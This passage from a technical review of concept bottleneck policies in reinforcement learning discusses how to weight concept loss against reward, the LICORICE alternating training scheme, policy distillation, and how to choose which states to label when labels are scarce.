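*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* includes the widest sweep of λ in reinforcement learning. With true concepts available at every step, Grupen trained ten policies with each of nine values from 0.01 to 10, mainly on versions of the cooking game. The baseline was PPO with the same network, including the narrow layer, but no concept loss.

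Agents with the concept loss earned as much reward as the baseline up to λ = 0.5. Their reward fell above 0.75 and dropped to zero at 5 and 10 everywhere except in the basic kitchen, where nothing blocks the agents and each has its own ingredients. In another kitchen, where a divider forces the two agents to pass items to each other, agents trained with λ = 10 made no progress. Grupen used λ = 0.1 for the main cooking experiments, well within the range where reward matched the baseline.

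Grupen attributes the collapse to the concept gradient overwhelming the reward gradient. This can happen in the predictor, but the action head gets no concept gradient. A predictor trained mostly by the concept gradient should become accurate, and the action head should then be able to learn from it, as in sequential training. Grupen tested a similar design by blocking the reward gradient from reaching the predictor, and the agents earned about as much reward as with joint training. However, this test was in the basic kitchen, the one environment where a high λ did not reduce reward to zero.

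Something else may therefore have contributed to the collapse. One possibility is gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit. Grupen's best setting was 0.5. If the limit applied to the whole network, as is common, clipping a concept gradient of length 10 would shrink every update about twentyfold, including the action head's. Optimisers that rescale each weight's updates, such as Adam, would partly undo this. Another possibility is the agents' narrow view. Each agent saw only a five-by-five window of squares, but its concepts included the positions of objects that could lie outside it. The predictor could not get the positions of these unseen objects right, so the concept loss may have produced large, noisy gradients throughout training.

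The sweep shows only half of the trade-off because it includes the reward at each λ but not the concept error. Grupen ran a related check in a different game, in which agents clean a river so that fruit will grow. Replacing every predicted concept with its true value lowered the reward slightly, which suggests that the agents were using a little leaked information but that their concepts mostly represented what they were named for.

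Zabounidis and colleagues trained their successful hard policies for robot tag with a weight of 10, the same value that reduced reward to zero in most of Grupen's kitchens. They tuned their settings extensively but don't report results for other weights. Both studies used forms of PPO, so even with closely related algorithms, a weight that fails in one environment can work well in another.

Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, put the bottleneck inside a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will see and what reward it will get. The agent was a simulated robot arm that learned to pick up objects and put them down. The concepts, such as whether a bowl is in the scene, formed a layer next to a residual channel. The concept loss was therefore weighed mainly against the losses for predicting images and rewards.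 Balloch chose the weights partly to keep the final concept accuracy above 80%. After pre-training on recorded demonstrations, average accuracy was 91.9%.

Balloch also trained a version without the concept loss, which is equivalent to setting its weight to zero. Agents with the concept loss adapted better when the target object changed or when an object began or stopped blocking the arm's path. When only starting positions changed, the versions did about equally well, perhaps because the concepts recorded which objects were present but not where they were. Here the concept loss seems to have helped the agent earn reward after a change, but the residual channel also made an incomplete concept list less restrictive.

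λ need not stay constant during training. *GRAIL* (2026) describes a neuro-symbolic agent, which combines neural networks with symbolic rules. Its concepts are spatial relationships, and a language model supplies rough functions for them to imitate at first. In the Atari game Kangaroo, the researchers compared weights of 0.3 and 1.0, with and without annealing, meaning that the weight shrinks as training goes on. With annealing, the agents learned faster and the starting weight mattered less.

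The agents in *GRAIL* also reached more goals as their concepts moved away from the language model's versions. If those versions were crude, the agents may have been learning better ones. They may also have been changing the concepts in whatever way earned more reward. The alignment loss can't distinguish these cases because it measures distance from the language model's functions, not from the truth. With true labels, annealing would be riskier, since little would stop the reward gradient from distorting correct concepts late in training.

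No published reinforcement learning study appears to report both reward and true concept error across a range of λ when labels are scarce. The shape of the trade-off in that setting is therefore unknown, and anyone building such an agent has to search for a suitable λ from scratch.

### Why λ does not carry over to a new task

λ multiplies one loss before adding it to another, so its effect depends on how large both happen to be. The size of the concept loss depends on its units. If the predictor in PixelCartPole misplaces the cart by 0.2 metres, the squared error is 0.04. In centimetres it is 400, and λ would have to be 10,000 times smaller to have the same effect. Rescaling every concept to the same spread, as Koh and colleagues did for the X-rays, removes this problem for continuous concepts. Discrete concepts have a similar one. A predictor that guesses at random has a cross-entropy of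 0.69 for a yes-or-no concept, but 1.79 for a concept with six possible values.

The number of concepts matters if the code adds up their losses instead of averaging them. Splitting the twelve DoorKey concepts into 44 yes-or-no concepts then changes the total, even though the information is the same. Koh and colleagues write their formula as a sum, so the total weight is 0.01 × 112 = 1.12 for the birds and 1 × 10 = 10 for the X-rays. These totals differ by a factor of about 9, while the two values of λ differ by a factor of 100.

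The two aims can count unequally even when λ = 1. Based on the X-ray errors in the table, the squared error is about 0.3 per concept, or 3 for all ten, compared with about 0.17 for severity. The concepts therefore made up roughly 17 times as much of the total loss as the task did at the end of training.

The scale of the reward also affects the balance between the two terms. Multiplying every reward by 10 makes the advantages and the policy's gradient ten times larger. In the one-number example, the first term becomes 10(*x* − 1)². At λ = 10, the predictor then outputs 0.5 instead of 0.09, although neither the task nor the concepts have changed.

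Many implementations of PPO remove this dependence by normalising advantages. In each batch, they subtract the average advantage and divide by the standard deviation. Advantages of 0.02 and −0.02 become 1 and −1, and so do advantages of 2 and −2. The scale of the rewards no longer affects the policy's part of the loss, though it still affects the value function's part.

Normalisation also changes how the balance shifts during training. Normalised advantages always have the same spread, so the policy's gradient doesn't fade just because the remaining differences between actions are small. The concept loss, however, usually shrinks as the predictor improves. A constant λ may therefore protect the concepts strongly at first and weakly later. Before a DoorKey agent first reaches the goal, every return is 0, so the advantages contain only the value function's errors. Normalisation scales those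 errors up to the usual spread, and the predictor receives a reward gradient that is pure noise.

### Letting the training procedure set the weight

**Running means.** Moreau and colleagues adjust the weight during training so that the losses stay on a similar scale:

1. Keep a running mean of the task loss and another of the concept loss.
2. Divide the first mean by the second.
3. Multiply the result by a fixed λ, which they set to 1, and use it as the weight on the concept loss.

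If the task loss averages 0.5 and the concept loss 0.02, the weight is 25, and each loss contributes about 0.5 to the total. This rescaling removes the effects of units and of the number of concepts. Moreau and colleagues used it only in supervised learning, on news articles, encyclopedia text and birds. They tested the effects of their new final layer and leakage penalty but not of the rescaling, so their results don't show whether rescaling beats a well-chosen constant.

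The formula would fail in PPO. Normalised advantages average zero, so at the start of each round, before the policy has changed, the policy's part of the loss is exactly zero, even though its gradient is not, because raising the probability of good actions would still lower the loss. Later in the round, the loss can be negative. Its running mean is therefore a very poor measure of how strongly it affects the network. Another drawback when labels are few is that the weight on the concept loss grows as that loss shrinks, which pushes the predictor to memorise the last details of 300 labelled states.

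**Gradient norms.** Comparing gradient lengths avoids the problem of zero or negative losses. Yan and colleagues do this for three extra losses that teach an image classifier where in the picture each concept appears. The first time one of these losses has a nonzero gradient, they measure the gradient's length over the network weights that the loss shares with the concept loss, and they measure the length of the concept loss's gradient. They then set the new loss's weight so that its gradient is a chosen fraction of the concept gradient's length, from a quarter to the whole, depending on the loss. They calculate this base weight only once. The new losses are absent for the first four passes through the data, and their weights then rise gradually over the next four.

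Yan and colleagues applied this only in supervised learning, and they left the concept and classification losses at equal, fixed weights. In a reinforcement learning agent, one could measure both gradients on the predictor's weights and set

λ = *r* × (length of ∇L_RL) ÷ (length of ∇L_C).

With gradient lengths of 0.3 and 6 and *r* = 1, λ would be 0.05. The calibration would have to wait until the agent had begun to earn reward, because a measurement on the first batch of a DoorKey run would set λ from noise. It would probably also need repeating, because both gradients change as the agent learns. The calibration also doesn't account for direction. Two gradients of equal length don't conflict if they point the same way, but if they point in opposite directions, they cancel and the predictor stops learning.

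**A limit on concept error.** Instead of choosing a price, a designer can choose an acceptable level: minimise L_RL while keeping L_C at or below some limit κ. Balloch's target of 80% accuracy was an informal version of this. The standard way to automate it is to let λ change during training, in which case it is called a Lagrange multiplier:

1. Update the network on L_RL + λL_C with the current λ.
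2. Measure the concept loss.
3. Add η(L_C − κ) to λ, where η is a step size, and set λ to 0 if the result is negative.

λ rises while the concept loss is above the limit and falls once it is below. In the one-number example, a limit of 0.04 requires *x* = 0.2, which corresponds to λ = 4. Starting from λ = 1 with η = 10, the first update raises λ to 3.1, the second to 3.3 and the third to 3.4, and it then creeps up towards 4. Nobody has to know the right weight in advance, and the units of the losses affect only how fast λ gets there.

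Researchers already use this method in reinforcement learning to enforce safety limits, but none of the concept-based agents discussed so far uses it to limit concept error. With few labels, concept error would be hard to measure. The loss on the training labels can be low even when the predictor is poor on other states, so some labels have to be held back. Holding back 60 of 300 DoorKey states gives 720 concept values to check. A measured accuracy of 95% on these values would have a standard error of at least 0.8 percentage points, and probably more, because values from the same state tend to be wrong together. The agent also keeps moving into new states, so the held-back labels go out of date. If the limit is lower than the error the predictor can reach, λ rises indefinitely, and the agent could end up like those in Grupen's kitchens at λ = 10.

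### Compromises that a weighted sum can miss

In the one-number example, every possible compromise is the best solution for some λ, but this isn't true in general. Suppose training could produce three agents, with the losses in the table below. Agent B is a reasonable compromise, since A has a much higher concept loss and C has a much higher reward loss.

| Agent | Reward loss | Concept loss | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 2 |
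|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

B never has the lowest total. Its total is lower than A's only if 0.6 + 0.6λ < λ, so λ must be above 1.5. It is lower than C's only if 0.6 + 0.6λ < 1, so λ must be below 0.67. No λ satisfies both conditions. A designer who tries many weights will see the best agent jump from A to C at λ = 1 and may conclude that nothing lies between them. On a plot of the two losses, B lies above the straight line from A to C, and a point above that line can never minimize a weighted sum of the losses.

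A limit on the concept loss can select B. A limit of 0.6 rules out A, and B has a lower reward loss than C. But training with a Lagrange multiplier may still fail to reach B, because each update of the network minimises a weighted sum of the two losses. λ would rise until training favoured C, fall because C's concept loss is well below the limit, and rise again once training returned to A. A penalty proportional to the square of the excess over the limit avoids this. If the penalty is 10 × (L_C − 0.6)² for any concept loss above 0.6, and there is no other concept term, the total losses are 1.6 for A, 0.6 for B and 1 for C.

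Real training may still produce an agent like B by accident, because gradient descent doesn't compare all possible agents. It is not known whether such gaps occur in concept bottleneck policies, and finding out would require training many agents and measuring both reward and concept error for each. A designer whose agents jump from one extreme to the other as λ changes could try a squared penalty before concluding that no compromise exists.

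## Learning concepts and actions in turns when labels are scarce

Every method for setting λ, by hand or automatically, relies on having a concept loss to weight. When labels are scarce, most training updates don't have one. Suppose an agent trains for four million steps, 500 of the states it visits have labels, and PPO updates the network on batches of 512 states. The average number of labelled states in a batch is then

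512 × 500 ÷ 4,000,000 = 0.064,

or about one label every 16 batches. If the labels fall at random, about 94% of batches contain none, and in those batches the predictor learns from reward alone.

The agent also gets little use out of each label. PPO learns only from the current policy's experience, so it makes a few passes through each batch, then discards it. With ten passes, each label contributes to ten updates in the whole run. Zabounidis and colleagues did not have this problem because their oracle function could compute the concepts for any observation, so every batch was fully labelled.

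### Raising λ and replaying labels

Multiplying λ by 8,000, the ratio of all states to labelled ones, gives the concept loss as much total influence on the predictor over the whole run as full labelling would, but the gradients are much less useful. In a fully labelled batch, the concept gradient is an average over 512 states, so the quirks of individual states mostly cancel out. With the larger λ, about 15 batches in a row have no concept gradient, and the next has a gradient from a single state, multiplied by 8,000 ÷ 512 ≈ 16. This update may teach the predictor that doors are closed whenever the agent is in row 3, and the reward-only updates that follow can undo whatever was correct in it.

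Gradient clipping would also cancel most of the increase. If the gradient from one labelled state has length 0.4, the larger λ increases it to about 6.2, and a clipping limit of 0.5 then reduces it to 0.5.

Changing the form of the concept loss does not supply the missing information either. For discrete concepts, Zabounidis and colleagues used the focal loss, a version of cross-entropy for concepts where some values are rare. In its usual form, it multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability that the predictor gives to the true value. At *p* = 0.9, the loss drops from 0.105 to 0.001, but at *p* = 0.1, it drops only from 2.30 to 1.87, which keeps easy examples from dominating the total loss. If five of the 500 labelled states show an open door, the focal loss gives those five more weight but does not add any new examples of open doors.

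Replaying stored labels works better. The training program keeps every labelled state and adds, say, 32 of them to each batch for the concept loss only. PPO can't reuse old experience freely, because its estimates of which actions are good depend on the policy that collected it. Concept labels stay correct when the policy changes, since an image of an open door shows an open door no matter which policy led the agent there. With 32 stored states in each of about 7,800 batches, the predictor sees each of the 500 labels about 500 times, and every update includes a concept gradient.

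Replay fixes the timing and much of the noise, but three problems remain. The other 512 states in each batch still have no labels, so the reward gradient can push the predictor toward false values for them. The stored labels may come from parts of the game that the agent no longer visits. The action head also has to learn from inputs whose meaning keeps changing. If the predictor starts to output "facing up" in states where it used to output "facing right", the action head's response to "facing right" may stop working, even though the game has not changed.

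### The LICORICE loop

LICORICE, the procedure of Ye and colleagues, removes the sum of losses altogether. It trains the predictor and the action head in turns:

1. Divide the label budget *B* over *M* rounds.
2. Run the current policy and collect more unlabelled states than the round's share of the budget can pay for.
3. Pick some of these states and ask the annotator for all their concept values.
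4. Train the predictor *g* on the labels bought so far, with some held back to decide when to stop.
5. Freeze *g*, so that its weights no longer change, and train the action head *f* with PPO on the values that *g* outputs.
6. Start the next round with the policy that results.

With 300 labels and three equal rounds, for example, the annotator would label 100 states from the untrained agent, 100 from the agent after one round of practice and 100 after two rounds. Supervised training on a few hundred images can run for as many passes as needed, and it takes almost no compute compared with millions of steps of play.

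The rounds matter because the first labels cover only the states that a nearly random agent reaches. In PixelCartPole, an untrained agent drops the pole within a few dozen steps, before the cart has moved far, so the predictor's first training images never show the cart near the edge of the track. In DoorKey, they show very little of the second room.

Testing the predictor on labels held back from the same period doesn't reveal the problem. Suppose a DoorKey predictor has a concept error of 0.02 in the first room and 0.20 in the second. For an untrained agent that spends 95% of its time in the first room, the average error is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.029. Once the agent is good enough to split its time evenly between the rooms, the same predictor's average error is 0.11, but a check on the early labels would still give 0.029.

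### One round against several

To test whether repetition helps, Ye and colleagues ran LICORICE for a single round, so that all the concept labels went to states from the start of training. They normalised reward by dividing it by what an agent given the true concepts earns. In PixelCartPole, the full method reached 1.00 and the single-round version 0.53. In DoorKey, the two versions earned the same reward, but concept error was 0.09 for the single-round version and 0.05 for the full method.

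The difference between the two games probably comes from the consequences of mistakes in each. In PixelCartPole, the predictor must estimate continuous values for images unlike any it has seen, and a few bad estimates in a row can drop the pole and end the episode. Mistakes matter less in DoorKey, where a wrong turn wastes a couple of steps. The action head can also adapt to consistent mistakes because it trains on the predictor's outputs rather than the true values. If *g* always outputs row 5 for a door in row 4, *f* can still learn the door's location from the wrong number.

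The DoorKey result is the more worrying of the two for anyone who wants to read the concepts, because an error of 0.09 over twelve concepts means about 1.1 wrong values per state, compared with 0.6 for the full method. A designer comparing only reward would have had no reason to prefer either agent.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the labels' source. Using several rounds instead of one also trains the action head on successive versions of the predictor, which could explain some of the gain in PixelCartPole. But stale labels are the simplest explanation for the higher concept error in DoorKey, because the predictor is frozen while the action head trains and learns only from labels.

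### What has to be frozen

In the formula *f*(*g*(*s*)), *g* covers everything between the image and the concept values. It usually consists of a feature extractor, which turns the image into a few hundred numbers, and a small final layer that turns those numbers into concepts. Many PPO agents share the feature extractor between the policy and the value function. In these agents, if a programmer freezes only the final concept layer, training the value function still changes the feature extractor, so the predicted concepts drift.

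Freezing the predictor therefore has to include the shared feature extractor. PPO can still train the action head and any layers used only by the value function. The value function then relies on features trained to predict concepts, which may omit information it needs to estimate future reward. Giving it a separate feature extractor solves this without weakening the bottleneck, because the value function only guides training and isn't used to choose actions afterwards. If the freeze worked, running *g* on the same stored images before and after a round of PPO should give exactly the same concept values.

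Each time *g* changes, *f* has to learn again. If the old predictor confused "up" with "right" in some corner of the grid, the action head may have learned to allow for the confusion, and that habit becomes a mistake once the predictor improves. In LICORICE, the last retraining of the action head includes a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a reference policy π₀ and a new policy π, one form of it is

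KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σₐ π₀(*a* | *s*) log [π₀(*a* | *s*) ÷ π(*a* | *s*)].

If the reference policy moves forward with probability 0.9 and toggles with probability 0.1, and the new policy uses probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.23. It is zero when the two policies agree.

This kind of penalty is useful in a game like DoorKey, where an action head trained from scratch would have to find the key, the door and the goal by chance again. With an earlier policy as the reference, the new head gets guidance at every step, even before it receives any reward. However, the earlier policy acted on worse concepts, so a heavy penalty could preserve its mistakes. The penalty also adds a weight to tune, but because *g* is frozen, a poor choice can harm the agent's behaviour but not its concepts.

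### Where the weighting goes

LICORICE has no λ, because it never adds the two losses together. Reward gradients cannot reach the predictor, so the agent can't learn to report a false key row as a code for an open door. (If the action head receives probabilities instead of definite values, it can still use whatever those probabilities happen to reveal. It just can't train the predictor to reveal more.)

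The designer still has to balance reward against concept accuracy, but the decision now sits in the schedule:

- **The number of rounds.** More rounds keep the labels closer to the states the agent currently visits. But each round buys fewer labels, and if the total number of steps is fixed, the action head gets less practice between changes to the predictor. Four million steps allow two million per round with two rounds, but only 400,000 with ten.
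- **The split of the budget.** An equal split spends as much on the untrained agent's states as on the final agent's. Saving most of the budget for later would give more accurate concepts where the finished agent spends its time, unless the first predictor is then too poor for the agent to make any progress.
- **The stopping rules.** Training of *g* stops when its error on held-back labels stops falling, regardless of reward. Training of *f* stops after a set number of steps, regardless of concept error. A short first round saves time, but the next labels then come from a less skilled agent.

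Unlike λ, these settings have no units that change with the game, so the designer doesn't have to rescale them. But their effects are harder to predict. Raising λ pushes training towards the labels, while adding a round can raise or lower both reward and concept error.

Reward also affects the concepts indirectly, through the states the agent visits. This usually helps, because an agent that learns to open the door provides images of the second room for labelling. But it can also leave the agent stuck. For example, if the first predictor has seen so few open doors that it always outputs "closed", the action head may respond by toggling the door forever. The next batch of states then shows the agent standing at the door and never the room beyond. The predictor can recover from this, because the new labels include plenty of open doors. If the agent never finds the key, however, the annotator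 gets no images of open doors, and extra rounds only add more labels of the first room.

### What reward can no longer improve

With a single round, LICORICE closely resembles the sequential training of Koh and colleagues. Their photographs and X-rays did not change during training, so they had no reason to retrain the concept predictor. An agent's data changes as it learns, so LICORICE repeats the sequence.

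Both schemes give up the advantage that Koh and colleagues attribute to joint training, which is that the task can refine the model's version of the concepts. In their results, only the bird task benefited. Joint training identified more bird species correctly and its concepts were slightly more accurate, so the refinement can't have mainly corrupted them.

In reinforcement learning, a frozen predictor loses two legitimate kinds of help. One is guidance about which errors to fix first. The concept loss treats a wrong door row and a wrong direction as equally bad, whereas the reward gradient would put the most weight on whichever error reduced the agent's reward most. A designer could restore some of this guidance by weighting important concepts more heavily in the concept loss, which changes the order in which the predictor fixes its errors but never rewards a false value.

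Training a predictor on concepts alone also loses data. Over four million steps, reward provides a lot of information about which parts of an image matter, and a jointly trained feature extractor learns from all of it, while a predictor trained only on concepts has 500 images. This loss could matter more than anything in the bird experiment, where every training image had concept labels. One possible remedy is to start *g* from the feature extractor of an agent trained on reward, then train it on the labels with no further reward gradient.

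There is little direct evidence on how large these losses are. Grupen's agents lost little reward when the reward gradient could not reach the predictor, but they had true concept labels at every step. For scarce labels, the best evidence is LICORICE's score in PixelCartPole, where an agent using a frozen predictor earned as much reward as one using the true concepts. The four concepts in that game describe its physics completely, so training the predictor on reward could have improved little.

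### Training a black box first and distilling it

A designer can also separate the two aims by first training an ordinary network to earn reward, without concepts, and then training a concept-based policy to copy it. This copying is called policy distillation. Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Policy Distillation* as a way to compress agents that play Atari games. Their distilled networks were much smaller than the originals but played as well, and a single network distilled from several game-specific agents outperformed them. The same method works when the copying policy has a bottleneck. Bekkemoen and Langseth (2025), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation*, use concept-based distillation to make deep reinforcement learning interpretable.

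The trained agent, called the teacher, plays the game and records its action probabilities in each state. The student trains to match them, typically by minimising the KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities to its own. This is much easier than learning from reward. In DoorKey, the teacher's probabilities directly train the student to toggle at a closed door, while an agent learning from reward is rewarded for toggling only if it goes on to reach the goal.

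For a student whose concepts have human names and true values, distillation changes when to buy the labels. The teacher is already competent, so its states include the second room and the open door from the start. The designer could therefore spend the whole budget at once, but it makes sense to keep part of it for the unfamiliar states that the student reaches by making mistakes the teacher would not. With a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, about 40% of 50-step episodes contain at least one. The teacher is a program, so it can supply the right action in these unfamiliar states for free, but their concept labels still cost money.

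The conflict between concept accuracy and performance remains under distillation. If the imitation loss can reach the predictor, it will train the predictor to encode information that the teacher has and the concepts leave out, just as reward would. The designer must again choose a λ or freeze *g*. If the predictor is frozen and the list of concepts is incomplete, the student can only copy the teacher's average behaviour over the states it can't tell apart.

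Averaging the teacher's actions across states that share the same concepts is sometimes good enough. In the version of DoorKey whose concepts can't show whether the door is open, the teacher toggles once at the closed door and then moves forward once through the open one. A student that can't tell the two states apart learns to take each action half the time. It needs 6 steps on average to get through, barely more than the 5.8 needed with the best random mixture of the two actions. In other games, averaging could fail badly. If the teacher passes an obstacle on the left in some states and on the right in others, and the concepts don't distinguish those states, the student may move back and forth in front of the obstacle.

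### Distillation without concept labels

A designer who has no concept labels can look for concepts inside a trained network by factorising its activations. *CRAFT* (2022) describes the factorisation for image classifiers. It collects the activations of one layer for many pieces of images in a table **A**, with a row for each piece and a column for each unit of the layer, and looks for two smaller tables with no negative entries such that

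**A** ≈ **UW**ᵀ.

Each column of **W** is a candidate concept, meaning a pattern of units that tend to be active together. Each row of **U** records how strongly each pattern is present in one piece of an image. For example, with three units and the patterns (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), activations of (2, 2, 1) are twice the first pattern plus the second. Because no entry can be negative, patterns cannot cancel each other out, which encourages descriptions that use few of them. For a new image, the method keeps **W** fixed and finds the non-negative amounts of each pattern that best reproduce the activations.

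A person then has to look at the images in which a pattern is strongest and decide what to call it. Until someone names it, the pattern has no true value, so concept error is undefined.

*Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reverses the order by naming the concepts before learning their values. Its student model copies a teacher agent that manages a mobile phone network. The network's operators name the concepts and link each one to a set of measurements, which a small neural network turns into a value between 0 and 1. The student learns these values without concept labels, through an extra linear layer, **Ac** + **b**, that must reproduce the teacher's outputs from the concept values **c**.

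Limiting a concept's inputs keeps it from depending on unrelated measurements, but doesn't guarantee that its value matches its name. If a concept is named "cell congested", replacing its value *c* with 1 − *c* and adjusting **A** and **b** gives the same outputs, so this part of the training can't determine whether 1 means congested or clear. A handful of labelled states would settle which meaning is right, and somewhat more would show how well the value matches actual congestion.

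Extracted concepts can drive an agent's behaviour even if they have the wrong names. Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, sorted a trained agent's internal features into clusters and treated each cluster as a concept. When Pravetz replaced the assigned cluster with another, the agent chose a different action in 69.4% of 2,500 interventions. The clusters clearly affect what the agent does, but they may not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

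The black box may also lack the concepts a person wants. Koh and colleagues trained standard networks on their two tasks, then tried to recover the named concepts with linear probes, which are simple predictors fitted to a network's internal features. The probes got 9.3% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 3.4% for a sequential bottleneck, and their error on the X-ray concepts was 0.68, compared with 0.53. The probes had concept labels to learn from, which factorisation does not have. A designer who needs particular concepts, such as the state of the door, is therefore safer training a predictor for them directly and using the teacher only for its actions and the states it reaches.

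## Choosing which states and concepts to label

A predictor that learns only from labels depends heavily on which states are labeled. With 300 labels for four million states, a training procedure can waste labels on nearly identical states, or on states that the predictor already gets right. LICORICE has a separate step to prevent each kind of waste.

### Why neighbouring states waste labels

An agent's situation changes little from one step to the next. In DoorKey, turning changes only one of the twelve concepts, the agent's direction. Stepping forward changes one coordinate and perhaps some of the blocked-square concepts, and pushing against a wall changes nothing. The door doesn't move during an episode, and the key doesn't move until the agent picks it up. An untrained agent usually runs until the time limit, so with a limit of 250 steps, 100 consecutive states come from one or two episodes.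 An annotator who labelled them would fill in 1,200 values, and 400 would be the coordinates of the same one or two keys and doors.

Suppose a concept's values in neighbouring states have a correlation of ρ = 0.95, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step. Then labels from 100 consecutive states estimate the concept's average only about as precisely as 100 × (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ) ≈ 2.6 independent labels.

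Ye and colleagues spread the labels out by accepting each state as a candidate with probability *p*, a step they call decorrelation. Candidates are then 1/*p* steps apart on average, and in the simple model the correlation between consecutive candidates falls to *p*ρ ÷ (1 − (1 − *p*)ρ).

| *p* | Correlation between successive candidates | Independent labels that 100 are worth | Steps needed for 1,000 candidates |
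|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 2.6 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 21 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 72 | 100,000 |

The extra steps use computing time but don't add work for the annotator, and even 100,000 steps are few compared with the millions in a full run. Random gaps between sampled states are also safer than fixed ones, because if an agent is spinning on the spot, every eighth state could show it facing the same way.

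The procedure gathers τ times as many candidates as the round's label budget allows it to label. With a budget of 100 labels and τ = 10, it collects 1,000 candidates and leaves 900 unlabelled. In DoorKey, Ye and colleagues measured the diversity of the collected states as 1.12 with decorrelation and 0.25 without it.

Decorrelation removes near-copies, but the candidates still reflect how much time the agent spends in each part of the environment. If the agent spends 95% of its time in the first room, about 95% of the candidates will show it. Changing that mix requires a rule for choosing among the candidates.

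### Asking where five models disagree

Such a rule is called an acquisition function. It gives every unlabelled candidate a score, and the annotator labels those with the highest scores. LICORICE scores candidates by how much several concept models disagree about them:

1. Train *N* concept models on the labels bought so far.
2. Run all of them on the unlabelled candidates.
3. Send the *b* candidates with the most disagreement to the annotator.
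4. Add the new labels and repeat until the round's budget is spent.

The models should agree where the existing labels make the answer clear. Elsewhere they have to extrapolate, and models that started from different random weights will often do so differently. Ye and colleagues used *N* = 5 and *b* = 20, so a round of 100 labels takes five batches. Choosing all 100 at once would be quicker, but many of them might show the same situation, and the first 20 labels could have been enough to resolve the models' disagreement about it.

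For a discrete concept, the measure of disagreement is the variation ratio, the share of models that did not vote for the most popular value:

*v*(*s*) = 1 − (votes for the most popular value) ÷ *N*.

Suppose the five models predict "closed, closed, closed, open, open" for the door in a DoorKey state. The variation ratio is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. It would be 0.2 if four had predicted "closed", and 0 if all five had.

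For a continuous concept, the measure is the variance of the models' predictions *g*₁(*s*), …, *g*_N(*s*) around their mean *ḡ*(*s*):

*v*(*s*) = Σᵢ (*g*ᵢ(*s*) − *ḡ*(*s*))² ÷ (*N* − 1).

If the five models put the cart in PixelCartPole at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the mean is 0.3 and the variance is 0.1 ÷ 4 = 0.025. (Dividing by *N* instead would change every score by the same factor and leave the ranking as it was.)

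### When all the models agree on a mistake

Disagreement between models is a poor way to find states unlike any labelled so far. If no labelled state has an open door, all five models will probably output "closed" everywhere. The variation ratio for an open door is then 0, and the annotator may never see the images that would correct the models. The annotator might still label an open door by chance if the models disagree about something else in the image, such as the agent's position in the second room.

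Models that combine neural networks with logical rules have a similar problem. They can reach right answers through wrong concepts, with high confidence in both. According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), a survey of such failures, labeling the most uncertain concepts corrects these failures with fewer labels if the uncertainty comes from a method designed to expose ambiguity in the concepts. Ordinary models' uncertainty is often uninformative, and choosing labels by it works less well.

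A designer can guard against this by balancing the labels for each concept. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) does so for image classifiers whose concepts come from a trained network's internal features. For each concept, it labels up to 500 images in which the feature is active, so the concept is probably present, and an equal number in which it is inactive. Half of the inactive images are random, and the other half are those most similar to the active ones. In DoorKey, the similar images would be views of the agent in front of a closed door, which help the predictor distinguish open doors from closed ones more than views of an empty corner do. The method still needs some signal that tends to accompany an open door, and there may be none in the first round of training.

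### One score for twelve concepts

LICORICE requests labels for whole states, so it needs one score per state, even when the models agree on eleven concepts and disagree on the twelfth. The obvious choice is to average over the concepts, as Ye and colleagues do with equal weights in a version of their rule that measures disagreement by entropy.

Equal weights can favour trivial disputes. Compare two DoorKey states:

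- **State A:** the models split three to two on whether the door is open and agree on everything else. The average variation ratio is 0.4 ÷ 12 = 0.033.
- **State B:** they split four to one on each of the four blocked-square concepts and agree on the rest. The average is 0.8 ÷ 12 = 0.067.

The average sends B to the annotator, although A contains the more serious doubt and the door may matter more to the agent.

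Even with equal weights, some concepts also influence the average more than others. With five models, the variation ratio of a yes-or-no concept can't exceed 0.4, because at least three models must give the same answer. A direction with four possible values can reach 0.6, and a coordinate with five or more can reach 0.8. Coordinates therefore influence the average more than the state of the door does. For continuous concepts, the variance depends on the units, just as the concept loss does.

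Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into a Graph of Concept Predictors*, address the problem for text classification. A large language model labels texts with a set of linked yes-or-no concepts, such as "the service was poor", and a small model learns to predict them. The uncertainty of a text is

(Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*H*ᵢᵖ)^(1/p),

where *H*ᵢ is the entropy of the small model's prediction for concept *i* and *w*ᵢ is a weight that grows with the number of other concepts it connects to. (The exponent *p* here has nothing to do with the acceptance probability.) At *p* = 1, the formula is a weighted average. As *p* rises, it approaches the largest single uncertainty, so one badly uncertain concept counts for more than several slightly uncertain ones.

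With equal weights, the formula gives B a higher score than A at *p* = 1 for the variation ratios above. The scores are tied at *p* = 2, and A's is higher at *p* = 3 (0.175 versus 0.139). A would also score higher at *p* = 1 if the door's weight were more than twice that of each blocked-square concept.

The full method of Yu and Zhao classified 68.4% of examples correctly on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with half of the budget needed to label every text. Without the uncertainty score, accuracy fell to 66.8%, and it also fell on the other seven benchmarks. This comparison removed the whole score and kept two other selection criteria, so it doesn't show whether the weights or the exponent helped. The weights also reflect how the concepts connect to one another. In a flat list like DoorKey's, no concept feeds into another, so importance would have to come from another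 source, most naturally the reward.

### What the selection steps added

Ye and colleagues tested decorrelation and the active selection of candidates by removing them from LICORICE one at a time. They ran both reduced versions in PixelCartPole, DoorKey, DynamicObstacles and Boxing.

The evidence for the full method comes from PixelCartPole and DoorKey. In Boxing and DynamicObstacles, a reduced version did as well or better, so neither step can be relied on to help in a new game. The evidence for these steps is also weaker than the evidence for spreading the labels over several rounds, which nearly doubled the reward in PixelCartPole.

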